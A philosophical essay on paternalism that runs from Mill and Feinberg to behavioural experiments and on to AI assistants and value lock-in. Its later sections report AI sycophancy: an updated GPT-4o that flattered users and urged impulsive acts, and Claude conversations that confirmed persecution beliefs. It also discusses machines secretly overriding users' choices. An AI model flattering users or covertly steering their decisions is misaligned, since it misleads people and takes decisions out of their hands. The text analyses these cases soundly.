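Mill also thought that a man's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if a better way exists. One can treat living in one's own way as part of wellbeing. Sealing Martin's well would then reduce his wellbeing by more than 1 unit, because he would also lose control over his home. If losing that control reduced his wellbeing by 3 units, he would still be better off with the well sealed, but if it reduced it by 8, he would not. On this view, autonomy matters a lot, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

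The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg refused to weigh autonomy in this way. He thought a competent adult rules her own affairs as a sovereign state rules its territory. Malm (2005) quotes his remark that sovereignty is "an all or nothing concept", so it makes no difference how much harm the government would prevent or how little force it would need. On this view, if Martin understood the danger and accepted it, the council could not make him fit even a free filter.

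Feinberg's view fits the way most people think about medicine. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation is minor and would save his life. The view is less convincing about seat belts, where the law takes a few seconds of a driver's time and may save him from a serious injury. Someone who accepts seat belt laws for the driver's own sake is already weighing autonomy against other things.

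Mill himself made an exception for people who want to sell themselves into slavery. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all his future liberty in a single act. "It is not freedom," he writes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." A person's right to choose is therefore weakest when the choice would end his ability to choose again. Drinking from a doubtful well doesn't usually end that ability, since someone who falls ill can still decide to stop drinking from it.

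### Insult and equal standing

Martin might resent the council's action even if it left him healthier and otherwise no worse off. On the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account, someone acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement or action for another person's, in a matter that is properly his to decide, because she thinks hers is better. This can be insulting whether or not it restricts him. If a helper secretly moves the diamond into box A, Fred gets both the box he asked for and the diamond, but the helper has still managed him instead of talking to him.

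On this account, whether an action is paternalistic depends on the helper's reasons, so some actions that look paternalistic are not. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that is grossly unfair to one side. Critics call this paternalism towards the weaker party, who agreed to the terms. Shiffrin replies that a judge may simply be unwilling to help one person exploit another, and needs no opinion on whether the weaker party chose foolishly.

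Jonathan Quong makes a more political objection in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He thinks a paternalistic government treats its citizens as unable to look after their own interests, and so denies their moral status as free and equal. His objection also covers policies that don't restrict liberty, such as a subsidy meant to steer people towards better choices. He thinks the benefits can sometimes justify such policies, but the denial of equal status still counts seriously against them.

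A mistake about a well does not seem to affect anyone's moral status. Nobody thinks people must be equally good at judging risks to matter equally, and the council can believe that Martin is wrong about his water without believing that he is stupid. If the evidence supports the council's belief, the belief itself can hardly wrong him. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, also argues that Quong's account would make impossible demands on us, because it counts such judgements as wrongs and we have a duty to reduce the amount of wrong in the world.

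Quong's worry is more convincing if it is about *social* status, meaning how people's neighbours regard them. If the council announces that the sixty are too ignorant to decide about water, other residents may stop listening to them about schools and roads. This harm depends on how the council behaves. A rule that closes every well above a set level of risk, including the councillors' own, is less insulting than an inspector who visits only the households that officials consider foolish. Similarly, a machine built to correct human errors is less insulting if it also corrects its builders' errors.

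### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's test

In Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, a man is about to cross and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river." But Mill limits this to cases where the harm is certain. If there is only a danger, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or distracted to think.

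By this standard, the council may warn Martin but not seal his well, because an 80% chance of poison is not a certainty. But Martin has heard the 80% figure and doesn't believe it, so, like the sixty, he has accepted only the risk he thinks he is taking. That makes him somewhat different from a man who knows the bridge is dangerous and has a good reason to cross.

Feinberg's soft paternalism deals more directly with mistaken beliefs, since it lets the state stop people from harming themselves when they are not acting voluntarily. *Mill versus Paternalism* calls this a severe weakening of Mill's absolute ban. *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of university lecture notes, says that misinformation, neurosis and clouded judgement can all make a choice nonvoluntary, and that stopping such a choice doesn't really violate the person's autonomy. For example, if Fred chose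 box A without knowing it was empty, he did not choose to have an empty box.

Martin is harder to classify because the council has already informed him. If people who hear good evidence and reject it still count as misinformed, soft paternalism allows the state to overrule anyone who disagrees with the experts. If they don't count, soft paternalism protects people only from mistakes that a warning would correct, so it doesn't protect Martin, who will probably become ill.

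Feinberg proposed a sliding scale on which the more serious and permanent the possible harm, the more fully voluntary a choice has to be. This is sensible, but someone has to decide where each case belongs on the scale. For Martin, it would be fairer to ask whether he has had a real chance to find out. The council could let him choose a laboratory, pay for the test and keep the well shut until the result arrives. If he still rejects the result from a laboratory he chose, it is hard to say that the decision is not his own.

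### Whether giving Fred box B is paternalism at all

Nobody calls it paternalism when an employee corrects a wrong address on her employer's letter. She is doing what he wants, although he wrote something else. Giving Fred box B looks like the same kind of help.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Nir Ben-Moshe distinguishes between a person who is mistaken by a standard within her own point of view and one who is mistaken only by a standard outside it. If helping Fred is paternalism, it is the internal kind, because his own wish for a diamond makes A the wrong box. A helper who gave him vegetables because she thought diamonds were vain would be applying an external standard.

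Helping someone achieve his own aims can still be paternalistic, depending on whether he can refuse the help. If the helper explains where the diamond is, hands Fred box B and offers to exchange it, she has left the decision with him. If Fred has heard the explanation and still insists on A, and she gives him B and refuses to exchange it, she has overruled him, even though she is serving his own aim.

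Ben-Moshe counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as part of her own point of view, which makes the internal standard easier to abuse. Fred would recognise his wish for a diamond at once, but he might not recognise what an ideal Fred would want after centuries of reflection. A government that claimed to know what ideal Fred would want could present almost any order as what Fred really wants.

### Correcting means but not ends

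Some writers think governments should interfere more than Mill or Feinberg would allow. Le Grand and New, in *Government Paternalism*, argue that people often show "reasoning failure", meaning that they fail to achieve their own ends. Interference may then reduce their autonomy somewhat but improve their wellbeing enough to make up for it. Their cases include smoking, saving for pensions and assisted suicide. Le Grand and New would let the state correct people's means but not their ends, because evidence can show that a plan won't work but not that a value is false.

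In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) is more willing to use force. She argues that people make predictable errors of reasoning, that advice often fails to correct them, and that banning an option is sometimes the kindest way to help people get what they want. For example, she would ban cigarettes, since most smokers care more about their health than about smoking. In her view, a ban must serve people's own long-term goals, work in practice, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be at least as efficient as any alternative. She does not think such laws are insulting, because the people who write them make the same kinds of mistakes.

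Sealing Martin's well might meet Conly's conditions. He wants to stay healthy, sealing the well would prevent the illness, and he would be 7 units better off on average. But if a filter would protect him almost as well, the council should give him one instead. Conly and Feinberg disagree most sharply about what the council may do if he refuses to use it. Conly could allow the council to require him to use it, but Feinberg could not if his refusal was voluntary.

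It is hard to correct people's means without judging their ends, because people have many ends. Martin wants to be healthy, but he may also want to live cheaply and keep officials off his land. A sealed well serves the first aim and defeats the others. If officials declare that health is his real goal and the rest are obstacles, they are judging his ends while claiming to leave them alone. The problem is worse when benefits and harms come at different times. If a man enjoys smoking at 30 and regrets it at 60, officials must decide which of his goals count, those he has at 30 or those he has at 60.

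Acland (2018), by contrast, argues that Le Grand and New are wrong to rule out correcting people's ends, because people can reason badly about those too. If Acland is right, this limit no longer protects the resident who would rather risk illness than abandon her family's well.

Officials can make reasoning errors too, and they have interests of their own. Interference can still be justified, but officials must show that their decisions would be better than the ones they replace, not just that people's own decisions are bad. They can show this most easily when one aim clearly matters more to the person than everything else at stake. This is true of the man approaching the bridge, because he must survive the crossing to do almost anything he hopes to do on the other side.

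### The shared well

The town's well is different from Martin's because forty of the people who drink from it want it closed. Mill held that liberty no longer protects a person's conduct once it poses "a definite risk of damage" to someone else. The sixty who vote to keep the well open accept the risk for themselves, but they also impose it on the forty.

The council can check whether it needs a paternalistic reason to close the well by leaving out the benefits to everyone who objects. If the well closes, each of the hundred residents loses 1 unit, for a total of 100. For the forty who don't object, closing it prevents an expected loss of 40 × 8 = 320 units. The council should therefore close the well even if it ignores the benefits to the sixty who object.

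| Well | Benefit to people who want it closed | Cost of closing it | Is a paternalistic reason needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's own well | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Town well, 12 residents want it closed | 96 | 100 | Yes |
| Town well, 40 residents want it closed | 320 | 100 | No |

The calculation assumes that the forty can't protect themselves unless the well is closed. If they could each get clean water elsewhere for 1 unit, as in the version where households decide for themselves, closing the well would not make them better off. It would help only the sixty, and would be paternalistic again. A council that wants to avoid paternalism should first look for a way to let people choose separately. Even then, it may have to protect the children of the sixty, who have not chosen anything.

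The number of people involved does not alone determine whether interference is paternalistic. Suppose a company owned the well and sold water to a thousand customers who knew the risk and wanted the water anyway. Shutting the company down would interfere with its owners to protect customers who had accepted the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this *impure paternalism* and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes. If the company instead polluted a river that other people drank from without agreeing to the risk, stopping it would be ordinary protection.

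Projects that affect everyone rarely let people choose separately. Nobody can opt out of a changed climate or a worldwide epidemic, and nobody could opt out of a future shaped by a very powerful AI. Many disputes that people describe as about paternalism are therefore about harm to others. When a project stops people from endangering everyone, its organizers usually don't need to claim that they know what is good for those people, and leaving out that claim is more honest and less insulting.

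This reasoning can also justify too much, since nearly anything people do affects someone else. Mill attacked a campaigner against alcohol who claimed that other people's drinking violated his "social rights" by weakening society. Mill replied that such a right would let everyone demand perfect behavior from everyone else. He thought punishment required a specific injury or a broken duty to others, so a police officer could be punished for being drunk on duty, but nobody should be punished simply for being drunk.

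The sixty may accept all of this and still deny that the water is dangerous. They would then see the closure as the forty harming each of them by 1 unit because of a groundless fear. Arguing about harm to others instead of paternalism doesn't settle whether the water is dangerous, but it focuses the dispute on that question, which evidence can help to answer.

### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky warns against paternalism with his rule that a helper should defer to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees. He applies it to governments too, and thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person is protesting. He allows exceptions, such as parents with young children, but calls even these dangerous.

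Yudkowsky argues that the rule against paternalism rests on the defects of human helpers, so a helper without those defects might not need it. He writes, "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." If Fred orders a genie to grant a dangerous wish and the wish kills him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred the genie and shooting him.

He is right that obeying a fatal wish doesn't help Fred, but this shows only that the genie should refuse, not that it should act on what Fred would want after further thought. Refusing leaves Fred free to wish for something else. It also need not be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, since the genie, like the judge, may just be unwilling to take part. Mill's argument about slavery supports refusal too, because a fatal wish would prevent Fred from making any others. Granting a different wish that Fred had rejected would need another justification.

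A very capable machine would know more than any friend, which strengthens the case for correcting people. Mill relied on individuals knowing their own interests best, and Yudkowsky's rule for friends relies on how badly we predict each other. Both arguments are weaker if the machine can predict what Fred would want. Still, a machine that knows where the diamond is can usually show Fred. If it understands him that well and still can't convince him by honest means, that is some evidence that it has misunderstood what he wants, or that its conclusion is too distant from his present aims to count as his.

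A machine's greater power strengthens the case against its correcting people, because its mistakes would be larger and harder to undo. It can have less reason than a friend to overrule people even if it is much more reliable. If a friend's corrections are right 80% of the time, and each gains 1 unit when right and loses 1 when wrong, the average gain is 0.6 units. If a machine's corrections are right 99% of the time and also gain 1 unit when right, but each wrong one does permanent damage and loses 1,000 units, the average loss is about 9 units. The machine would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time for its corrections to be worthwhile.

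Irreversibility can also be a reason to refuse Fred's wish, since granting it may be impossible to undo. In both cases, it favours the action that leaves the most room to change course later. The exception for genies therefore holds in a limited form. A powerful machine may refuse an irreversible wish that goes against Fred's own aims, but it should not impose an irreversible correction that he rejects. This is less helpful when refusal is also irreversible, such as when Fred asks for a drug he needs within the hour.

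Yudkowsky also worried about overprotective machines. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people safe from pain and distress without regard for their liberty. He hoped that people under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would live by a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, instead of having a machine arrange every detail of their lives. He also expected the machine to respect freedom because people want to be free. Feinberg would probably find this too weak, because on his view a person's control over her own life does not depend on whether somebody else predicts that she would want it.

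### Locking in values

*Value lock-in* happens when a technology or institution fixes certain values so firmly that later generations can't change them. Some people who work on AI safety connect it closely with paternalism. A machine that corrects a request relies on a judgement about what the person really wants or what would be good for her. A town can vote out a council that seals too many wells, but if a machine were powerful and lasted for centuries, its designers' judgements could govern people who never had a chance to dispute them.

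If neither our values nor future people's are better supported, we have no special reason to prefer our own, and future people are the ones who will have to live with the result if we impose ours. So the fact that their values will be products of their circumstances, just as ours are, doesn't show that we do no wrong by imposing ours.

A machine could try to avoid judging people's values by increasing their options. Researchers have a measure for this called *empowerment*, which is roughly how much a person's choice of action can influence what happens to her later. A machine that wanted to empower Fred could open both boxes without knowing whether he cared about diamonds. The approach has several problems:

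- People often have to give up options to get what they want. One autopilot that tried to preserve a pilot's options kept the craft hovering when the pilot was trying to land.
- If the measure depends on what people believe they can do, lying can increase it. A machine could tell a prisoner that a useless lever opens the door.
- Someone has to decide which options matter. Cutting an apple into eight gives a person more things to pick up, but she can no longer have a whole apple.
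- One person's options can reduce another's. Keeping the town's well open lets the sixty go on using it, but takes safe water away from the forty.

Even a machine built to leave people alone therefore needs some values. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about machines that would carry out each person's extrapolated wishes separately. The programmers would still have to decide who counts as an individual and what people may do to one another, even though this sounds like the least paternalistic design. A six-month-old baby doesn't want to grow into an adult, though her parents want it for her, so a machine that followed only the baby's volition might let her develop into something else. Yudkowsky would start with humanity's collective volition because it could later choose to give everyone separate control, whereas a system of separate wishes could not revise its own basic rules.

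He hoped that a collective system would also correct its designers' mistakes by looking for things people would come to regret. In his words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But this safeguard depends on the machine's own prediction. If it has misunderstood what people want, it may also fail to foresee their objections, so people need a way to stop it by actually objecting.

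## Choosing whether to inform, steer or override

A helper who knows that box A is empty has options besides obeying Fred or taking the decision away from him. Yudkowsky lists six ways of helping, from letting Fred take the empty box to setting fire to it. They differ in how much of the decision they leave to Fred.

### Eight responses to a mistake

Yudkowsky gives his six responses in no particular order. The table ranks them from least to most intrusive and adds two that governments often use. A *default* is what a person gets if they do nothing. A *cooling-off period* is a delay during which they can change their mind.

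| Response | What it costs Fred in autonomy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Let him take A and learn from it | Nothing, although he chooses without a fact the helper could have told him | The harm is too serious to learn from, or he will never face the choice again |
| Advise him to ask for B | Very little, since he can ignore the advice | He doesn't trust the helper |
| Open both boxes | Very little, and he doesn't have to trust anyone | Nobody can open them in time, or he can't interpret what he sees |
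| Make B the default, and give him A only if he asks again | A little, because inertia may decide for him | He doesn't notice that he had a choice |
| Make him wait a day for A | The freedom to act at once | The choice is urgent, or he will be just as wrong tomorrow |
| Hand him B and refuse to exchange it | The choice itself, though he knows what happened and can protest | The helper has misjudged what he wants |
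| Secretly move the diamond into A | His control over the result, and any chance to object | The helper has misjudged what he wants, and nobody finds out |
| Destroy A | The option, permanently | The helper is wrong about anything that matters, since nobody can restore the box |

The order is rough, and the last three places are open to dispute. Destroying box A is more drastic than moving the diamond, but Fred can see the fire and complain about it. Suppose the council secretly fitted a filter to the town's well. The residents would keep their well and stay healthy. But if the filter later clogged, no resident would know to change it, and the sixty would take their good health as proof that the water had always been safe. Secret help therefore damages the evidence people need for their next decision, whether or not it is also wrong because it is dishonest.

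The best response also depends on what has gone wrong. Fred has a false belief, so information can help him, but making him wait a day would help only if he used the time to look in the boxes. Waiting helps people who act in anger or can't resist what is in front of them. European Union law gives online shoppers 14 days to return most goods, which helps someone who bought a coat on impulse, but not someone who still believes two weeks later that the pills he bought will cure his diabetes.

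Defaults mostly affect people who have no firm view or never get round to deciding. If box B is the default and 90 out of 100 people accept it, the helper can't conclude that all 90 wanted it, since some may not have read the form. A project that treats acceptance as agreement will overestimate how many people share its views.

### When to go further

A sensible rule is to start with the mildest response that could work, and to do more only when that has failed or clearly would fail. How far to go depends on four things:

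- **Whether the person can answer.** A helper who can talk to Fred should ask him what he wants. If Fred is unconscious, the helper should do what he would most probably want, and return the decision to him when he wakes up.
- **The stakes.** An empty box is hardly worth a quarrel, but a serious illness may be.
- **What people can undo.** If Fred can recover from the harm, there is less reason to interfere. If he can reverse the interference, it is easier to justify.
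- **Confidence in the diagnosis.** The helper has to be sure that Fred is wrong by his own standards.

By this rule, a helper should tell Fred where the diamond is, and give him box A if he still asks for it. Martin could lose much more by drinking from his well than Fred could by taking box A. Keeping the well shut until his chosen laboratory reports gives Martin a cooling-off period and new information, and the council can easily reverse it. Sealing the well permanently needs a stronger case.

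The council's confidence in its diagnosis should change after it has talked to people. Suppose many people have wells like Martin's. Of those who drink from them, 90% are mistaken about the danger, and the other 10% would accept the risk even if they knew how large it was. The council explains the evidence to everyone. Some of the mistaken people stop drinking the water, so mistaken people make up a smaller share of those who carry on:

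chance that someone who carries on is mistaken = 0.9 × (1 − *q*) / [0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1]

Here *q* is the share of mistaken people whom the explanation convinces. Suppose also that sealing a well raises a mistaken owner's wellbeing by 7 units on average and lowers any other owner's by 1 unit. Each owner also loses 2 units when officials overrule them at home.

| Mistaken people whom the explanation convinces | Chance that someone who carries on is mistaken | Average effect of sealing that person's well |
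|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | +3.5 units |
| 70% | 73% | +2.8 units |
| 90% | 47% | +0.8 units |
| 95% | 31% | −0.5 units |

The better the explanation, the more likely it is that someone who rejects it has different values. A council can therefore have a stronger case for sealing wells if it has explained the danger badly. Explaining well is still better, because an owner who is persuaded gains the 7 units without the loss of 2. If distrust of the council keeps *q* low, the council should have someone else explain the danger before it seals any wells. Someone who agrees with Feinberg that autonomy can't be weighed would stop at explaining, whatever the figures.

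### What people do when they can inform or restrict

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) put about 14,000 Americans in much the same position as Fred's helper. Each participant decided whether to intervene in a stranger's choice between a certain $4 and a gamble with equal chances of $10 and nothing. The stranger was going to gamble because he had the odds wrong, and would have preferred the $4 if he had known them. The participants knew all this, and they knew that the researchers would carry out one decision in five.

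In the first study, which had 8,004 participants, some could give the stranger the $4 and take away his choice. Others could tell him the true odds and let him choose. Either way he would end up with the $4, so participants who cared only about the result should have been equally willing to do either.

| Cause of the stranger's mistake | Participants who restricted his choice | Participants who informed him |
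|---|---|---|
| He had miscalculated the odds | 33.5% | 85.9% |
| He had received wrong information | 30.0% | 87.5% |

Most people were willing to inform the stranger, but only about a third would overrule him. It made little difference whether the mistake was his own fault. Luck egalitarians might have expected it to matter more, but intervening cost the participants nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have paid as much to help a careless stranger as an unlucky one. Republicans and other participants made very similar decisions. Bartling and colleagues suggest that political disputes about paternalism may be more about whether policies work than about how much people value freedom.

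A second study, with 6,033 new participants, repeated the experiment and added a group who had to choose for the stranger. In this group, 69.8% gave him the $4. The other 30.2% gave him the gamble, although they knew he would prefer the $4 if he understood the odds. Perhaps they thought he was too cautious, since the gamble pays $5 on average.

The researchers used these results to estimate how many people hold each of several views. They assumed that nobody would intervene if they thought it bad for both the stranger's welfare and his freedom, and that everyone would intervene if it improved his welfare without reducing his freedom.

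- The 35.4% who restricted his choice were *welfarists*, who judge an intervention only by its effect on welfare, and they agreed with the stranger about what was good for him.
- Another 34.4% were *libertarian paternalists*, who want to help people get what they would choose if informed, but without taking away their options. This is the difference between the 69.8% who chose the $4 for him and the 35.4% who forced it on him.
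- A further 17.5% did not even inform him. The researchers counted them as welfarists who thought the gamble was better for him.
- The remaining 12.7% would inform him even though they thought the gamble was better for him.

People in the last group were willing to help the stranger choose something they thought was worse for him. These shares were estimated by comparing groups, because each participant made only one decision. Informing the stranger always worked in this experiment, so the results don't show how many people would overrule someone like Martin, who has heard the facts and rejected them.

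### Imposing one's own ideals

Interveners usually know less about the other person's wishes, so they have to guess. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied how they do it. In 2018, 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne decided which of three payments a later participant would be able to choose. In one set, the options were:

| Option | Paid that day | Paid six months later |
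|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €3 | €10 |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 |

Participants could remove options from another person's choice, but they could also send a message or mark an option as one they advised against. Their pay did not depend on what they did. Even so, they removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle option 12% of the time, and the most patient option 5% of the time. About 38% never removed anything. When participants did remove an option, they said in 65% of cases that having fewer options was better for the other person, and in 26% that it was worse.

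Ambuehl and colleagues compared two explanations for why people restrict others' choices. People who know that they give in to temptation might try to protect others from the same weakness. In that case, those who made impatient choices for themselves would impose the most patience on others. Alternatively, people might impose their own ideals, in which case the patient ones would be the strictest. The results supported the second explanation. Among those who ever removed an option, the most patient let others take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, when the largest amount on offer was only €4 to €6, depending on the set of options.

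Economists often justify such restrictions by saying that immediate rewards tempt people into choices they would otherwise avoid. But the participants intervened no less when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, which removed the temptation of immediate money. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, as someone might disapprove of the contented neighbour who would rather have cheap water now and be ill later.

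They did pay some attention to what the other person thought. They gave about €0.31 less in early money to people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than to people who were impatient and happy about it. They still interfered with the contented people, but less.

The participants also overestimated how similar other people were to them, which made it hard to see how much they were interfering. Among those who ever removed an option, 29.5% of the most patient quarter restricted more people than they thought, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. A patient person may therefore believe she is stopping a few extreme choices when she is stopping fairly ordinary ones.

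The sums were small, but the same tendency appeared in opinions about real policies. Lighter drinkers, for instance, gave more support to higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. Most participants who restricted others thought they were helping, so a project that acts for everyone can't rely on sincere concern for people's welfare to prevent this error.

### Knowing what someone wants and knowing that they understand

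Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested whether interveners would stop imposing their own tastes if they knew what the other person wanted. The two experiments involved choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a lottery. The intervener knew the lottery's odds and could let the other person choose or impose one of the options. Grossmann varied how much the other person knew about the odds.

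Interveners overruled the other person more than 60% less often when that person had full knowledge. Telling Fred where the diamond is may therefore reduce both the chance that he makes a mistake and the chance that other people take over.

In the second experiment, Grossmann told some interveners which option the person would choose if fully informed. This information affected what they imposed about as much as their own preference did. Interveners imposed the certain sum in 79.6% of cases when both people preferred it, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed it in only 52.2% of cases and the certain sum in the rest. Grossmann suggests that interveners may find it easier to justify imposing an option that cannot lead to regret.

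Interveners can also benefit from other people's ignorance. In Grossmann's model, an intervener scores each option partly by her own taste and partly by the other person's:

score = *φ* × (1 if she prefers it, otherwise 0) + (1 − *φ*) × (1 if the other person prefers it, otherwise 0)

Suppose *φ* is 0.4 and she prefers the certain sum. If someone who would also prefer the certain sum takes the lottery by mistake, the score falls from 1 to 0. If someone who would prefer the lottery takes the certain sum by mistake, the score falls only from 0.6 to 0.4. She therefore has five times as much reason to correct the first mistake as the second. If *φ* is above 0.5, the second mistake raises the score, so she would rather not correct it.

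Grossmann calls it "paternalism by omission" when officials leave people misinformed because the error leads them to choose what the officials favour. For example, he thinks health officials don't correct people who overestimate the risks of smoking because the error discourages smoking. In his experiments, most interveners provided information when they could. The minority who withheld it were more likely to intervene, but only about 3.3% of participants seemed to be keeping people ignorant as a deliberate strategy.

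### AI assistants that agree too readily

AI assistants face the same choice every day. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a letter giving her employer a week's notice, but the contract she has shared with it requires a month. The assistant could write the letter as she asked, write it and point out the requirement, or write it with a month's notice and tell her about the change. It could also change the date without telling her, or refuse to write the letter. Pointing out the requirement takes only a few seconds of her time and leaves the decision to her, so the assistant would rarely have a good reason to go further.

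An assistant that assures her a week is fine does worse than one that lets her make the mistake. Developers call such excessive agreement *sycophancy*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

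OpenAI blamed a combination of changes to the model's training. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would block future releases over such problems even if users' ratings were good.

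A thumbs-up records what a user likes at that moment. Fred might give one to a helper who praised his choice of box A, and he would have no reason to take it back until he opened the box. Training a model on such ratings can therefore serve people's actual preferences in ways that go against their informed ones.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They used automated methods that protected users' privacy. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people talked about relationships or how to live. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed judgement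 on a partner or relative, or wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

One in a thousand is a low rate, but it would amount to 10,000 conversations in every 10 million. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could not follow users after the chat ended. It also found that such conversations had become more common over time, though it did not establish why.

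Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. But when there were signs that users had acted on what Claude told them, ratings fell below average if they had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, and stayed high if they had adopted a false belief. This fits what we would expect from regret as a test. A user may soon regret sending a message that doesn't sound like her, but she won't know anything is wrong if she has come to believe something false.

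### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says it should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a program fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may say so but should then do it the user's way. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being overly paternalistic. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, a standard based on informed preferences. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and Anthropic thinks it should generally favour autonomy.

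OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, takes a similar position in its 2025 versions. It says an assistant should speak up, without preaching, if a conversation seems to be going against the user's long-term goals or if the user has the facts wrong. The assistant should then generally follow the user's instructions even if it disagrees. Exceptions include high-stakes situations, such as a user threatening to harm themselves or someone else. The assistant also must not steer users towards its own agenda, for example by hiding relevant facts.

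Both companies therefore favour advice and evidence in ordinary cases, and allow stronger responses as the danger grows. Anthropic tends to give Claude general considerations to balance, while OpenAI more often describes steps in which the assistant first raises a concern and then defers. Anthropic's approach can adapt to unusual cases, but users may find it harder to predict.

Neither approach works unless training produces the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic.

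### Guidance that people ask for

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively help people flourish, as well as avoid harming them. It recognises that this could become paternalism if a system pushed users towards hidden views about the good life and called the result benevolent.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities decide what the system should aim at. Some people might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others might choose one that helps them keep to their long-term goals. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces users' goals for them. A woman who asks her assistant to remind her at midnight that she wanted to stop scrolling has consented to guidance. If the developer instead decided that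 everyone should be in bed by midnight, it would be imposing its own view.

This gives an assistant a good reason to go further with some users than with others, but consent has limits. Someone who agreed to reminders hasn't agreed to let the assistant lock her phone. She may also change her mind at midnight, so it would be safer for her and the assistant to agree in advance on what it may do and how she can cancel, perhaps with a delay so that she can't do so on impulse.

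Laukkonen and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution, and they expect much future research to focus on defining and testing what such systems should aim for. Flourishing can include health, meaning, character and close relationships, and its parts vary between cultures and people. Laukkonen and colleagues think the central technical problem is building systems that can reason about these goods and the trade-offs between them. A system that measured life satisfaction well but meaning badly might end up promoting satisfaction because it was easier to measure.

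They also accept that people must still find ways to live with each other's values. Letting both individuals and communities choose doesn't resolve a disagreement between them. A religious community might want an assistant that discourages its members from leaving, while one of its members wants help to leave. If the community's choice governs her assistant, she faces the same kind of imposition that the authors oppose, though it comes from people closer to her.

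Many users will never choose a setting, so they will get the developer's default. An assistant that follows instructions by default will tend to leave their mistakes alone, while one that promotes their wellbeing by default will correct people who never asked to be corrected. A developer could reduce the problem by asking each user a plain question at the start, such as whether they want the assistant to speak up when it thinks they are making a mistake, but it would still need a default for anyone who skips the question.

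## Who may decide what other people would want, and how to check them

A developer that sets the default for people who skip the question is deciding for them, and so is a council that closes the town's well on the best evidence. Both may be right about what people would want if they were better informed, but that does not explain why they should be the ones to decide.

### More votes for people who know more

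Mill objected to officials running people's private lives, but he saw a vote as power over others. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he therefore proposed giving educated people extra votes, though never enough to outvote everyone else combined.

In the town's survey, 26 of the 30 well-informed residents wanted the well closed, as did 14 of the other 70. If each well-informed resident had two votes, the town would close the well by 66 to 64 instead of keeping it open.

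The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he first argued that uninformed and irrational people should choose not to vote, and later that the law should stop them from voting. He thinks *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, is at least less unjust than giving everyone a vote. He compares voters to jurors. We would not want to imprison a defendant if the jury had ignored the evidence, and he thinks people have a similar claim not to live under laws that incompetent voters chose. The forty residents who fear the water could make this complaint about the sixty.

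### What makes you boss?

The usual argument for epistocracy, as Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets it out in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), is that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that only an elite knows them. David Estlund instead denies that people who know the answers should therefore rule, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he writes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. Unlike a patient who agrees to let a surgeon operate, most of us never agreed to obey our governments.

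Estlund sees the appeal of epistocracy, and accepts that superior knowledge seems to give people some claim to power. But he thinks their knowledge can justify their power only if people with a wide range of views could accept that they know more. In a debate with Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or graduates know best. He thinks this possibility is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept their rule.

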